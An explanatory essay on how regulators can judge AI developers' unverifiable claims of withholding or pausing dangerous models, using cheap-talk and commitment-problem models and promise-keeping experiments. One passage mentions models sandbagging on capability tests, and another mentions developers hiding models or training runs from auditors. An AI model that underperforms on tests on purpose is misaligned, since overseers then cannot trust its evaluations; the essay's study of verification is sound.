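# The credibility of AI developers' unverifiable claims of restraint

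## What do developers claim when they claim restraint, and why can regulators not check it?

A claim of restraint is an AI developer's statement that it is holding back a dangerous capability or will do so in future. In April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced that it had built a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. It said it would not put the model on general sale and would give it only to a few partners, for defending computer systems. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, promised that if a future model reached the level of danger the company labels "Critical", it would halt further development until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

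Regulators hear both sorts of statement and often have to decide what to do about a company before they can find out whether its statements are true. The company usually gains from being believed, whichever sort it makes. Anthropic's statement concerns a withheld capability, which is something a developer says its model can do but that the developer has not released or has removed. OpenAI's statement is a committed restraint, which is a promise not to train, deploy or use a system under stated conditions. Most such promises appear in a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, the first frameworks appeared in late 2023, and more than a dozen companies have since published their own.

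### Four claims and the evidence for them

Sorted by content, claims of restraint come down to four:

- The capability exists, and the company is withholding it.
- The company has removed the capability, or the model never had it.
- Nothing stronger exists inside the company.
- The company will stop under stated conditions.

To check that a withheld capability exists, a regulator needs to use the model, preferably the version without safeguards that developers keep for their own testing. This is fairly easy, because a tester can watch the model break into a test machine, and Anthropic let outside groups, including government organisations, test Mythos Preview. The withholding is harder to check. Anyone can see that a model is not on sale, but outsiders cannot see what the company does with it. Anthropic's own staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, more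 than a month before the announcement. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that systems in internal use often run with fewer safeguards, and with more access to company infrastructure, than any customer gets. So a regulator who wants to know how far the restraint goes would need records of internal use as well as the model.

A developer's claim that its model lacks a capability is hard to verify. One way to keep a capability out of a model is to filter the training data, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent research has shown that filtering can stop models from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats. An outsider who wanted to confirm that a capability was missing would need the training data, about which companies usually disclose little, and would then have to try hard to draw the capability out. Failing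 to do so would prove little, because the tester may have used the wrong prompts or tools, or the model may be sandbagging, which means performing differently on a test than in real use.

Developers themselves have trouble determining what their models can do. Anthropic reported that late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview it found oversights that put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model then in development. It did not conclude that Astra had reached that level until 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI had the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the data and the staff who built the model, and it still needed more than three weeks of further testing to settle the question. A regulator with only a written summary is much less able to settle it.

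In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as "our latest, most capable model". Taken literally, this means the company had no stronger model internally. Testing Mythos Preview could not confirm this, because the company could have a stronger model that it does not present. *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, gives the example of a laboratory that deceptively chooses which model to show its auditors.

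Computing records would help regulators check these claims. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes "compute accounting", in which the developer proves what each job on its chips was and shows that the jobs add up to the full capacity of its data centres. If the accounts cover 97 per cent of capacity, any secret training must fit into the remaining 3 per cent. The method works only if the company has declared all its chips, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats verification as a check that declarations are complete as well as correct. Training records can also understate what a model can do. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that using more computing power to run a model can raise its effective capabilities far beyond what its training alone would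 suggest.

In *Regulating AI Development*, a paper for the Hoover Institution, Steven Koonin (2026) argues that AI is harder to inspect than nuclear weapons. A weapons programme needs reactors or enrichment plants that satellites and air sampling can detect, whereas training a large model on rented computers looks from outside like forecasting the weather. His argument applies most to hidden projects in other countries. Regulators know who the big American developers are, and Koonin grants that domestic oversight can make companies within a jurisdiction more transparent and accountable. But regulators still cannot tell from outside whether a known company is running a second, unannounced model. Kwon and Casper note that a federal bill introduced in 2025 would let officials demand code, data and weights, yet officials cannot ask about systems they have never heard of.

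A promise to stop concerns future conduct, so no document can show whether the developer will keep it. Today a regulator can examine only its terms. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* defines as levels of capability that would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards. The terms also set out who decides that a model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, two company officers assign the risk level. At both companies, then, the duty to stop begins with the company's own finding. The company can also rewrite the terms. Eleven days after OpenAI first said that Astra might be Critical, it announced that it would rework its framework.

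When a developer says it has already stopped, it is making a claim about the present, which logs could confirm. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. It said its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. The public saw no logs. The government knew of the earlier decision to delay Astra's release because OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" it, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

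### What "unverifiable" means

Weights, test results, computing logs and plans are private information, which the developer has and the regulator does not. Developers have good reasons to keep some of it secret. Charnock and colleagues note that if a company published how it divides its computing between internal and public models, rivals could infer its research strategy or learn of a new training run long before release. Details of safeguards could help people get around them. They also list a less respectable reason: admitting to having models that work with little human supervision could attract regulators' attention. A refusal to disclose looks the same from outside whether the company is protecting a trade secret or avoiding scrutiny. The same is true when a company redacts passages from a published report, which leaves outsiders with the conclusion and only part of the evidence. Meta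 has committed to explaining its redactions where it can do so without creating undue risk.

A second obstacle is expertise, which more documents would not supply. Mythos Preview did so well on many of Anthropic's objectively scored tests that the tests stopped being informative, and the company acknowledged that its assessments increasingly rely on subjective judgment. Even with the complete file, an official would have to second-guess the judgment of people who work with the model every day. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) against relying entirely on governments to have the necessary technical skill and agility.

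AI systems can also change faster than developers report on them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require large developers to send regulators quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day through February. By March it may be substantially different, although each change looked too small to report. At the end of the quarter, regulators receive a summary without the underlying test data, and neither statute gives them an independent way to check it. Federal access to models depends on developers' consent. Koonin notes that the June 2026 executive order, under which laboratories can share models with federal evaluators, is voluntary and rules out any reading of it as mandatory licensing.

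"Unverifiable" here means that this regulator cannot check a claim at an acceptable cost before it has to decide. Each of those conditions can change, so an unverifiable claim may still be checkable in principle. Brundage and colleagues give rough cost estimates, which they call very uncertain. For $300,000 to $600,000, an auditor could test a system through its ordinary interface for a few weeks to a few months. That would catch dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal, but it would miss undisclosed training runs and any deliberate concealment. To detect major hidden runs, auditors would need full access over several years, at several million dollars a year, which Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 to be very difficult at best.

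The main barriers are probably access and time rather than money, since a few million dollars is little to a company that trains frontier models. If the developer cooperates, a regulator might confirm within weeks that a withheld capability exists, but the claim that nothing stronger exists could remain unverified until long after the decision it was meant to inform.

### Which way interests pull

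Missing evidence matters more because developers and regulators do not always want the same thing. Their interests do overlap to some extent. Brundage observes that developers want the public to trust them, and that each wants to know that its rivals are taking precautions, so that it need not cut corners to keep up. But developers' and regulators' interests also diverge in several ways.

A developer may understate danger to avoid rules. Under OpenAI's framework, a finding of "Critical" halts work on a valuable model until safeguards are ready, and the people who make the finding work for the company that would bear the loss. This gives them a reason to read ambiguous results as falling just short of Critical. The incentive does not determine the outcome, since OpenAI did declare Astra Critical and released it with that designation later in September (OpenAI, 2026).

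Developers may also benefit from overstating capability, since customers and investors like powerful products. Gizmodo called the news of Mythos Preview a "de facto advertisement" and said it followed a tradition of stressing a model's dangers to show off its power. Anthropic's decision not to put the model on general sale counts somewhat against that reading, although a limited release can also be good publicity.

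Overstating danger can also slow rivals. A company that already pays for expensive safeguards gains if alarmed lawmakers impose the same expense on everyone else. But a sincere company would ask for the same rules. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of Anthropic's revised safety policy, the company argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a company that holds back alone may fall behind. A regulator therefore can't tell from a request for industry-wide rules whether the motive is real fear, commercial calculation or, quite possibly, both.

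Developers' statements usually reach several audiences at once. Anthropic, for example, said that a "large increase in capabilities" led it to keep Mythos Preview off general sale. A regulator may hear that a danger exists but the company has it under control, so new rules can wait. An investor hears that the company has something its competitors may lack, but that selling it will be delayed. A competitor gets evidence that such a model is possible and that a rival has one, which is a reason to hurry, though the rival's caution might also leave room to slow down.

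Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had presented the company's slowdown as keeping an old promise. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. In these statements about pausing, each company was describing its safety practice and, intentionally or not, its standing against the other.

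A regulator cannot correct for bias in a developer's claims without knowing its direction and size, and these depend on which audience mattered most to the company when it chose its words, which the regulator does not know. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that anyone can make freely, that cannot be checked and that bind nobody. Such a statement may be true, but a developer for whom it is false could make it just as easily.

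A costly signal, the opposite of cheap talk, is an act that reveals something about the actor because an insincere actor would find it too expensive. OpenAI's August pause looks like one. The company reported research delays and estimated that its new monitoring adds computing costs of about a fifth of those of the inference (the running of trained models) it covers. But outsiders know about the delays and added costs mainly from OpenAI, so for now these are also claims that would need to be checked.

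Even a regulator that is sure of a developer's sincerity faces the commitment problem, in which others doubt a sincere promise because the developer will later benefit from breaking it. A company can sincerely promise to stop at a limit that is years away, but when it reaches that limit it has a finished model, customers waiting for it, and rivals that made no such promise. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, citing its competitors' pace as part of the reason, Semafor reported.

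## How does misrepresenting a fact differ from misrepresenting an intention?

Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause does not show that the pledge was a lie, because the company may have meant it at the time and changed course later. But if a developer says that its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, and the model can, the claim was false when the developer made it, whatever the developer does afterwards. Someone with the weights and enough time could find out that it was false.

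By contrast, when OpenAI promised to halt development at the "Critical" level, it committed itself to a future act, which nobody could check in 2025. The promise also expressed an intention that OpenAI either had or did not have, so the company could have misrepresented it. But the evidence of that intention is in people's minds and perhaps their emails, and testing a model will not reveal it.

A false statement or a broken promise is not necessarily a lie. Most philosophical definitions of lying have three parts, as Pepp explains in *Truth Serum, Liar Serum, and Some Problems about Saying What You Think is False*: the speaker says something, believes it to be false, and intends the listener to believe it because the speaker said it. A developer that honestly underestimates its model says something false without lying, though the danger to the public is the same. Promises fit the definition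 less neatly because people who promise do more than describe their plans. But promising also implies an intention to keep the promise, so someone who promises without that intention misrepresents what they intend.

### Four ways to break a promise

Suppose a developer promises not to deploy any model above a certain capability threshold without specified safeguards, and three years later it deploys one. This could have happened in four ways:

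- The promise was insincere from the start. The company wanted lawmakers to leave it alone and never planned to hold anything back.
- The company meant it and then changed its mind, perhaps because its researchers came to think the threshold was too low.
- The company meant it, but its situation changed. A rival released a similar model, say, or a new chief executive took over who had never made the promise.
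- The company kept the letter of the promise by using an escape clause, such as a provision that lifts the restriction once a rival has deployed a comparable model.

A promise is a lie only if the company making it does not intend to keep it. But whether or not the company was sincere, outsiders usually see the model on sale and a statement explaining why circumstances justify it. The statement is weak evidence of sincerity, because an insincere company would also say that circumstances had changed. Anthropic's reference to its competitors' pace is consistent with a sincere promise followed by a change in incentives. It is not evidence of bad faith, but it does not rule out bad faith.

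It also isn't always clear whose intention counts. A chief executive may sincerely make a promise that the head of sales already plans to get around, and the people who drafted it may never have considered what they would do when the time came to keep it. Courts can treat an insincere promise as fraud, but someone then has to prove what the company intended when it made the promise.

Escape clauses are hard to classify because a company that writes one expecting to use it has said nothing false, though readers may believe the promise is firmer than the text makes it. *Malleable Lies* studied similar wording on a high-stakes television game show. Contestants talked before playing a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both would do better by cooperating. Those who made conditional statements, or only implied that they would cooperate,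 were less likely to cooperate. The study's explanation is that people who plan to betray the other player but dislike lying choose words they can later defend as true.

The evidence from game show contestants is some reason to discount a developer's hedged promise. But contestants have few honest reasons to hedge, whereas a developer that fears falling behind may be able to promise sincerely only that it will stop if its rivals do. A regulator can tell from the hedge how little the company has promised, but can't learn much about the company's honesty.

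### What inspection can and cannot fix

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when war is costly and both sides would do better to agree on its likely outcome without fighting. He argued that rational leaders miss such agreements for two main reasons. First, leaders have private information about their own strength and resolve, which they can exaggerate or conceal to gain in bargaining. Second, even when a deal would suit both sides, at least one of them may have an incentive to break it later, which is known as the commitment problem.

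Fearon illustrates the role of private information with the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. It could not simply announce this, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win might have spoiled the plan. A developer with a dangerous model faces a similar problem. Regulators may not believe the developer if it only says the model is dangerous, while publishing proof, such as working attacks on widely used software, could cause the harm it says it wants to prevent. An inspector who tests the model and keeps the details secret avoids both problems.

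Inspection does much less for the commitment problem. Fearon's main case is a state whose rival is growing stronger. Suppose that in every period the rival demands a share of something worth 1 in total, and the declining state either accepts or goes to war. The rival would win a war now with probability p₁, and a war later with the higher probability p₂. Let c be the cost of war to the declining state, and let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that both states give to the next period compared with the present one. The declining state does better to attack at once whenever

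δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Suppose a rival's chance of winning a war will rise from p₁ = 0.3 to p₂ = 0.8, and the discount factor δ is 0.5. The declining state will attack unless war would cost it at least 0.4, even if the rival offers it everything in the first period. Both states would prefer some division to war in every period, but the rival will demand more once it is stronger, and nobody can stop it. Fearon stresses that the two states understand each other's motives perfectly and that "there is no private information" in this model.

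A regulator could know everything about a developer's present models and still be right to doubt its future conduct. Even if it tested every model, read every email and concluded that the chief executive sincerely means to stop at the limit, the developer would still be tempted to break the promise when it got there, and the chief executive may have left by then. In Fearon's model, the declining state attacks because it fears the terms it will have to accept later. Similarly, a regulator that expects to have less power over a developer in three years has a reason to make rules now, even if it believes the developer today. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to states racing to build superintelligent AI, and treats the commitment problem as the greater danger.

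The comparison is limited because companies, unlike Fearon's states, have an authority above them that can enforce a bargain. A government can punish a developer for breaking a legally binding promise, and a developer can bind itself by making a breach expensive. Fearon grants that uncertainty about motives can make commitment problems worse, so inspecting a company's plans and budgets also has some value. A regulator that keeps inspecting will learn of a breach sooner, though perhaps only after the company has deployed the model.

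### The promise inside "we are withholding this model"

A claim of restraint often contains both facts and a promise. A regulator who relies on the claim "We are withholding this model" is relying on at least four things, even though it sounds like a single statement about the present.

| What the developer says or implies | What it concerns | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The model exists and can do what the company says | A fact about the model | Testing the model |
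| Only the people the company has named can use it | A fact about the company's conduct | Access logs, including logs of internal use |
| The company is holding it back because it is dangerous | A present motive | Internal documents from the time of the decision |
| The company will go on holding it back | A future act | Nothing available today |

When a developer says it is withholding a model, the present tense can hide a claim about what it intends to do later. Outside groups could test Claude Mythos Preview and confirm that it was as capable as Anthropic said, but no test could tell them how long the company would keep it off general sale. A regulator that confirms the capability may feel that it has also confirmed the restraint, and relax. That would be a mistake, because the more capable the model is, the more the company could gain by releasing it.

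The motive matters because a company may keep a model off the market for reasons other than danger. It may lack the computing power to serve the model to millions of people, or may be waiting for a better moment to sell it. In either case, the restraint will end when that reason no longer applies, whether or not the model has become any safer.

Promises also contain factual claims. A developer that says it will stop at a threshold implies that its tests can show when it gets there and that it has not already passed it. Inspectors can check both claims, so a regulator can examine much of a promise without learning whether the developer will keep it.

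### Do people lie more about facts or about intentions?

In *Lying About What You Know or About What You Do?*, Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2013) compared the two kinds of misrepresentation in one game, played by students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. Two players each had 40 points, which they could keep or contribute to a joint project. The return on a contribution was equally likely to be low, intermediate or high. Only one player knew the return, and the other could not see what this informed player did.

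A contribution helped neither player when the return was low and helped both when it was high. In the intermediate case, a player who contributed lost 10 points and gave the other player 60. If both contributed, each earned 90 points, and if neither did, each earned 40. A player who kept the points while the other contributed earned 100, so contributing was best for the pair but reduced the contributor's own earnings.

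The informed player could send a message before the other player chose. In one version of the game, the message had to say whether the return was low, intermediate or high. In another, it had to say whether the informed player was contributing. Messages cost no points and were not binding. If lying bothers people only a little, theory predicts that the type of message makes no difference. In the intermediate case, informed players should say whatever gets the other player to contribute, and keep their own points.

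The language affected both what informed players said and what they did. In the intermediate case, they told the truth 20.6 per cent of the time when they spoke about the return and 41.1 per cent of the time when they spoke about their own contribution. When the messages were about the return, 86 per cent of informed players kept their points, which economists call free-riding, compared with 67 per cent when the messages were about their own contribution.

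One possible reason is that a player who talks about her own contribution gives up little by being truthful. If she says she will contribute and then does, she gets 90 points instead of 100. A player who talks about the return can avoid lying only by admitting that it is intermediate, and in theory the other player then keeps his points and leaves her with 40. Another possible reason is that players hear "I contribute" as a promise and dislike breaking a promise more than misstating a fact.

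To find out which it was, the researchers ran a version in which informed players chose first and then sent the message "I have contributed" or "I have not contributed". Players could avoid lying just as easily as before, but the message no longer promised anything. Free-riding rose to 83 per cent, close to the rate for messages about the return, so the promise itself seems to have kept some players from free-riding. Serra-Garcia and colleagues suggest that people feel more responsible for a mismatch between their words and the facts when they can still change the facts, as they can after announcing what they will do.

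The evidence for this is not strong. If the language made no difference, chance would produce a gap in truth-telling as large as the observed one about 6 times in 100, and the comparison with the after-the-act version gives no stronger evidence. Most promises were also broken. The percentages imply that only about a third of the players who announced a contribution in the intermediate case made one.

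Listeners did not give promises more weight than statements of fact. Uninformed players contributed 61 per cent of the time after hearing that the return was high, 53 per cent after hearing "I contribute", and 39 per cent when there were no messages. In a version where they could see that the informed player had contributed, they contributed 88 per cent of the time, a much stronger response than to either kind of statement.

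### Why people keep promises

The game in *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) is closer to the regulator's position, because the listener cannot always tell whether the other player cheated. Player A could walk away, leaving both players with $5, or trust player B. If A trusted B, B could take $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die, which gave B $10 and gave A a five-in-six chance of $12. An A player who got nothing did not know whether B had cheated or the die had come up badly.

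When B players could send a note beforehand, 67 per cent rolled, against 44 per cent when they could not. Across this version and another in which walking away paid $7, 79 per cent of those who promised to roll did so, compared with 33 per cent of those who could have promised and didn't. Charness and Dufwenberg attribute this to guilt. They argue that people feel bad about letting others down, and feel worse the more they think the others expected.

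Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, tested this account by switching partners. Students in Jena, Germany, exchanged messages in pairs, and most promised to roll. The computer then picked one student in each pair to decide, and gave half of these deciders a new partner, who had usually received a promise from somebody else. The new partners did not know about the switch, so their hopes were about as high as those of the original partners. Deciders who had promised to roll did so 73 per cent of the time when they kept their original partner. When their new partner had received another student's promise, they rolled 54 per cent of the time, about as often as deciders who had promised nothing. People seem to care about keeping their own word, but rather little about expectations that someone else has raised.

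This matters when a company's leadership changes. Like the deciders whom Vanberg switched, new chief executives inherit promises that other people made, and regulators still rely on those promises. The parallel is imperfect because a new chief executive speaks for the same company, while Vanberg's deciders had no connection with the person who had made the promise. Still, a regulator would be unwise to assume that a successor will feel bound by a predecessor's promises.

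Later experiments mostly support these findings. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeated Charness and Dufwenberg's game with a double-blind procedure, to test whether people had kept their promises only because an outsider might judge them, and got statistically indistinguishable results. In *The Persistent Power of Promises*, Ederer and Schneider (2018) had 707 students in Zurich and at Yale play a version with larger payoffs, and some of the students made their choice three weeks after sending their message. Between 55 and 58 per cent of players rolled when they could send messages, compared with between 35 and 38 per cent when they could not. The three-week delay made no noticeable difference.

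*Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?* reaches a more sceptical conclusion. Players who made promises in its trust game were more trustworthy, even when the experimenters never delivered the message. But when the experimenters restricted the messages to prevent promises, average cooperation did not fall. On this reading, promises don't make people trustworthy, but trustworthy people are more likely to make them. A promise would still be a useful sign of character, as long as untrustworthy people did not make it too. Publishing a safety framework is a weak sign of an AI developer's character, because more than a dozen developers have done it.

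### Groups and companies

Companies make promises as groups, and groups seem to be worse than individuals at keeping their word. Nielsen, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Teams Promise But Do Not Deliver*, ran Charness and Dufwenberg's game at Ohio State University with individuals and with two-person teams, whose members talked over a chat program and had to agree on each decision. Teams made clear promises to roll about as often as individuals (56 and 57 per cent of the time), but individuals kept 60 per cent of these promises and teams kept 27 per cent. Teams that could not send messages rolled 21 per cent of the time, so a team's promise was weak evidence that it would roll.

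The teams on the receiving end did not account for this. A clear promise raised their willingness to trust about as much as it did when individuals played individuals. Trusting a team that had promised to roll earned $2.70 on average, compared with $5 for walking away.

The chat logs show what teams intended when they made their promises, evidence that regulators almost never have. Close to half of the teams decided what they would do before sending their first message. Of those that had already decided not to roll, 36 per cent promised to roll anyway. Those promises were lies from the start, and without the logs nobody could have told them apart from promises made in good faith and later abandoned. One team that chose not to roll agreed that the money was "worth the guilt". Coders found no team that talked about rolling in order to be consistent with its message.

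Talking to each other seems to have been the cause. In another version, one person decided alone and shared the earnings with a silent partner. These deciders rolled 61 to 65 per cent of the time, more often than individuals playing for themselves (45 per cent). Nielsen and colleagues suggest that teammates who talk support each other's selfish choices, whereas people deciding alone don't want to disappoint a silent partner.

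None of these experiments involved a company. The experimenters set the payoffs and knew the truth, so they could count the lies. Outsiders can't do that for AI developers because they don't know which broken promises were insincere. The experiments show that some people will give up money to keep a promise that nobody can enforce, and that talking a decision over with a partner can weaken that willingness. They cannot show how often a company will keep its word.

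Students at Tilburg earned only about €12 for an hour's play, and someone who gives up a few cents to avoid breaking a promise might not give up a finished model worth billions. But the players were anonymous and had no reputation to protect. A developer deals with the same regulators for years, makes its promises in public, and employs people who may resign or complain if it breaks them. These pressures could make companies more reliable than students.

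A more serious gap is that the payoffs in these games never changed between the promise and the choice, even in Ederer and Schneider's experiment, where three weeks could pass. The games therefore show how people behave when they know from the start what they will give up by keeping their word. Fearon's commitment problem arises when payoffs can change after the promise, and a developer that promises to stop at a limit several years away cannot know what it will give up by stopping.

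The results of Serra-Garcia and colleagues also don't justify believing a developer's promises more than its reports about its models. Students in their game faced no penalty for misstating a fact. A company that does so may leave behind test results that contradict it and may face legal action, but it can usually explain a broken promise as a change of plan. Its lawyers will probably check a claim about what the model can do more carefully than one about what the company will do in three years.

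## When does a statement nobody can check carry information?

A regulator that cannot check a claim of restraint can still ask which developers would make it. Suppose the regulator thinks that 30 per cent of developers are restrained, and a developer says that it is holding back. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, gives the regulator's new belief:

P(restrained | claim) = 0.3h / (0.3h + 0.7u)

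Here h is the share of restrained developers that would make the claim, and u is the share of unrestrained developers that would. If every developer would make it, h and u are both 1, and the regulator's belief stays at 30 per cent. If all restrained developers but only half of the unrestrained ones would make it, belief rises to 46 per cent. If only a tenth of the unrestrained ones would, it rises to 81 per cent. A regulator that started at 5 per cent would reach only about 34 per cent in that last case.

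A claim of restraint that nobody can check gives a regulator information only if restrained and unrestrained developers would say different things. A firmer tone or a longer document adds information only if unrestrained developers would hesitate to copy it. Once almost every company claims restraint, the regulator learns more from a company that declines to do so than from all the others.

If an unrestrained developer would gain nothing from being believed, it might not claim restraint. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a company that wants to put an employee, Sally, in a demanding job if she is able and in an easier one if she is not. Only Sally knows whether she is able. If she would hate a job that did not suit her, she tells the truth, and the company can rely on her word without testing her. If she wants the demanding job either way because it pays better,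 she says she is able, and the company learns nothing.

How much cheap talk conveys depends on how closely the speaker's interests match the listener's, and an AI developer's interests match a regulator's only in part. Farrell and Rabin reject both the view that cheap talk is never credible and the view that it reliably leads people to the best outcome.

### How much a biased developer can convey

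*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models communication between two parties whose interests partly match. To apply the model here, let the danger of a new AI system be a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The developer knows this number and the regulator does not. The regulator wants safeguards as strict as the danger, while the developer wants them lower by an amount b, which the regulator knows. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual safeguards and the ones it wants. The developer sends a message, which does not itself affect either side's loss, and the regulator then sets the safeguards.

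Exact honesty cannot last in this game. Let b be 0.12, and suppose the regulator believes every report. A developer whose system has a danger of 0.6 will report 0.48 and get the safeguards it wants. A regulator that expects this will add 0.12 to every report, so the developer will report 0.36 instead. Whatever correction the regulator applies, the developer can anticipate it and subtract another 0.12.

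Vaguer messages solve part of the problem. If the regulator responds to only a few messages, the smallest lie available may be too big to be worth telling. Suppose there are two messages, "lower danger" and "higher danger", with a boundary at x. A regulator that hears "lower danger" knows only that the danger is between 0 and x, so its best choice is the midpoint, x/2. After "higher danger", its best choice is (1 + x)/2. For developers to use the messages truthfully, a developer exactly at the boundary must not care which one it sends. The safeguards it wants, x − b, must therefore lie halfway between the two that the regulator would set:

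x − b = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], so x = ½ + 2b

With b = 0.12, the boundary between "lower danger" and "higher danger" is at 0.74, and the regulator sets safeguards of 0.37 after the first statement and 0.87 after the second. A developer at 0.74 wants safeguards of 0.62, which is 0.25 from either level. A developer at 0.70 wants 0.58, which is closer to 0.37, so it truthfully says "lower danger". A developer at 0.80 wants 0.68, which is closer to 0.87, so it truthfully says "higher danger". No developer gains by lying, even though nobody checks its statement.

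An admission that goes against the developer's interest is more informative to the regulator than a reassurance. "Higher danger" places the system in roughly the top quarter of the scale, whereas "lower danger" only rules out that quarter. A true reassurance can also mislead. A system with a danger of 0.73 truthfully counts as "lower danger", but it gets safeguards of 0.37, about half of what it needs.

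With more messages, the same halfway condition requires each category to be 4b wider than the one above it. The widths must add up to 1, so N messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. For b = 0.12, this expression is 0.48 with two messages and 1.44 with three, so the maximum is two. For b = 0.25, it is 1 with two messages. The boundary between the two categories is then at 1, so no developer says "higher danger". When b is 0.25 or more, the regulator learns nothing and sets safeguards of 0.5 for everyone.

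Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, calculated the limits for several values of b. In their game, the speaker wants a higher number, but the same results hold in reverse if the speaker wants a lower one.

| Gap between the two sides' wishes (b) | Most messages that can carry meaning | Regulator's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
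| 0.04 | 4 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.026 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 |

Even two crude messages remove more than half of the error the regulator would make if it heard nothing. The lack of trust also hurts the developer, whose average loss at b = 0.12 is 0.050, compared with 0.014 if the regulator always knew the truth. So a developer that doesn't yet know how dangerous its next system will be would commit to honest reporting if it could. Once it knows that the danger is high, it would rather be free to shade the report.

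The table gives the most that talk can convey, and the actual amount may be less. If the regulator ignores everything developers say, they have no reason to choose their words carefully, and the regulator is then right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and one always exists. Farrell and Rabin think it absurd to expect one where interests agree, because people normally start from the literal meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. A regulator that is cynical about every claim could still cause one.

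Safety frameworks also sort AI systems into a few broad levels, such as OpenAI's "Critical". Companies have practical reasons for this, but the model also suggests that a regulator may be able to believe a broad label from a company whose precise score it would have to distrust. This holds only if the label affects the company's interests roughly as the model assumes, and a company that must stop work when it announces "Critical" may have a much larger b than 0.12.

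### "We will slow down if you do"

When a developer talks about its own future conduct, being believed can change what it wants to do. Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for such statements. A statement is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if, once the listener believes it, the speaker has a reason to carry it out. Suppose someone wants to eat with a friend and says which restaurant she is going to. Her statement is self-signalling because she would not want to send her friend to the wrong place, and self-committing because once her friend is on the way there, she wants to go there too.

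Developers' promises often depend on what their rivals do. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). Whether such a promise means anything depends on what each company would gain by breaking it. The table shows the payoffs to the company making the promise in two games that Farrell and Rabin use, with slowing down and racing as the choices.

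| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 7 | 9 |
| The speaker slows down and its rival races | 5 | 0 |
| The speaker races and its rival slows down | 8 | 8 |
| Both race | 6 | 7 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, "we will slow down if you do" fails both tests. Racing earns the speaker 8 instead of 7 if its rival slows down, and 6 instead of 5 if its rival races. So the speaker has no reason to keep its promise, and it wants its rival to believe the promise whether or not the speaker plans to keep it. The condition "if you do" does not help, because the speaker still gains by racing after its rival slows down.

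The stag hunt is named for two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch rabbits alone. In this game each company prefers restraint if the other is restrained, since slowing down together earns 9 and racing past a slower rival earns 8. The promise is therefore self-committing. But the game theorist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that such a promise may carry no information. A company that plans to race also wants its rival to believe the promise, because it earns 8 if the rival slows down and 7 if the rival races. If companies make the promise whatever they plan, h and u in Bayes' rule are both 1 again, and the promise does not change the rival's belief.

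The rival also takes a serious risk by trusting the promise, because slowing down alone earns nothing. If the rival thinks the speaker will slow down with probability p, it does at least as well by slowing down only when 9p ≥ 8p + 7(1 − p), or p ≥ 7/8. A regulator that relies on the promise to restrain both companies needs the rival to be at least that confident.

Farrell and Rabin took Aumann's argument seriously but suspected that talk would help anyway. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this with students in Barcelona, who played stag hunts with similar payoffs. When one player could first send a note saying what they intended to do, both cooperated 86 per cent of the time. Without notes, both cooperated 13 to 21 per cent of the time, depending on the payoffs. Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma with the same kind of note, in which 79 per cent of the senders said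 they would cooperate, but only about one in ten of them did.

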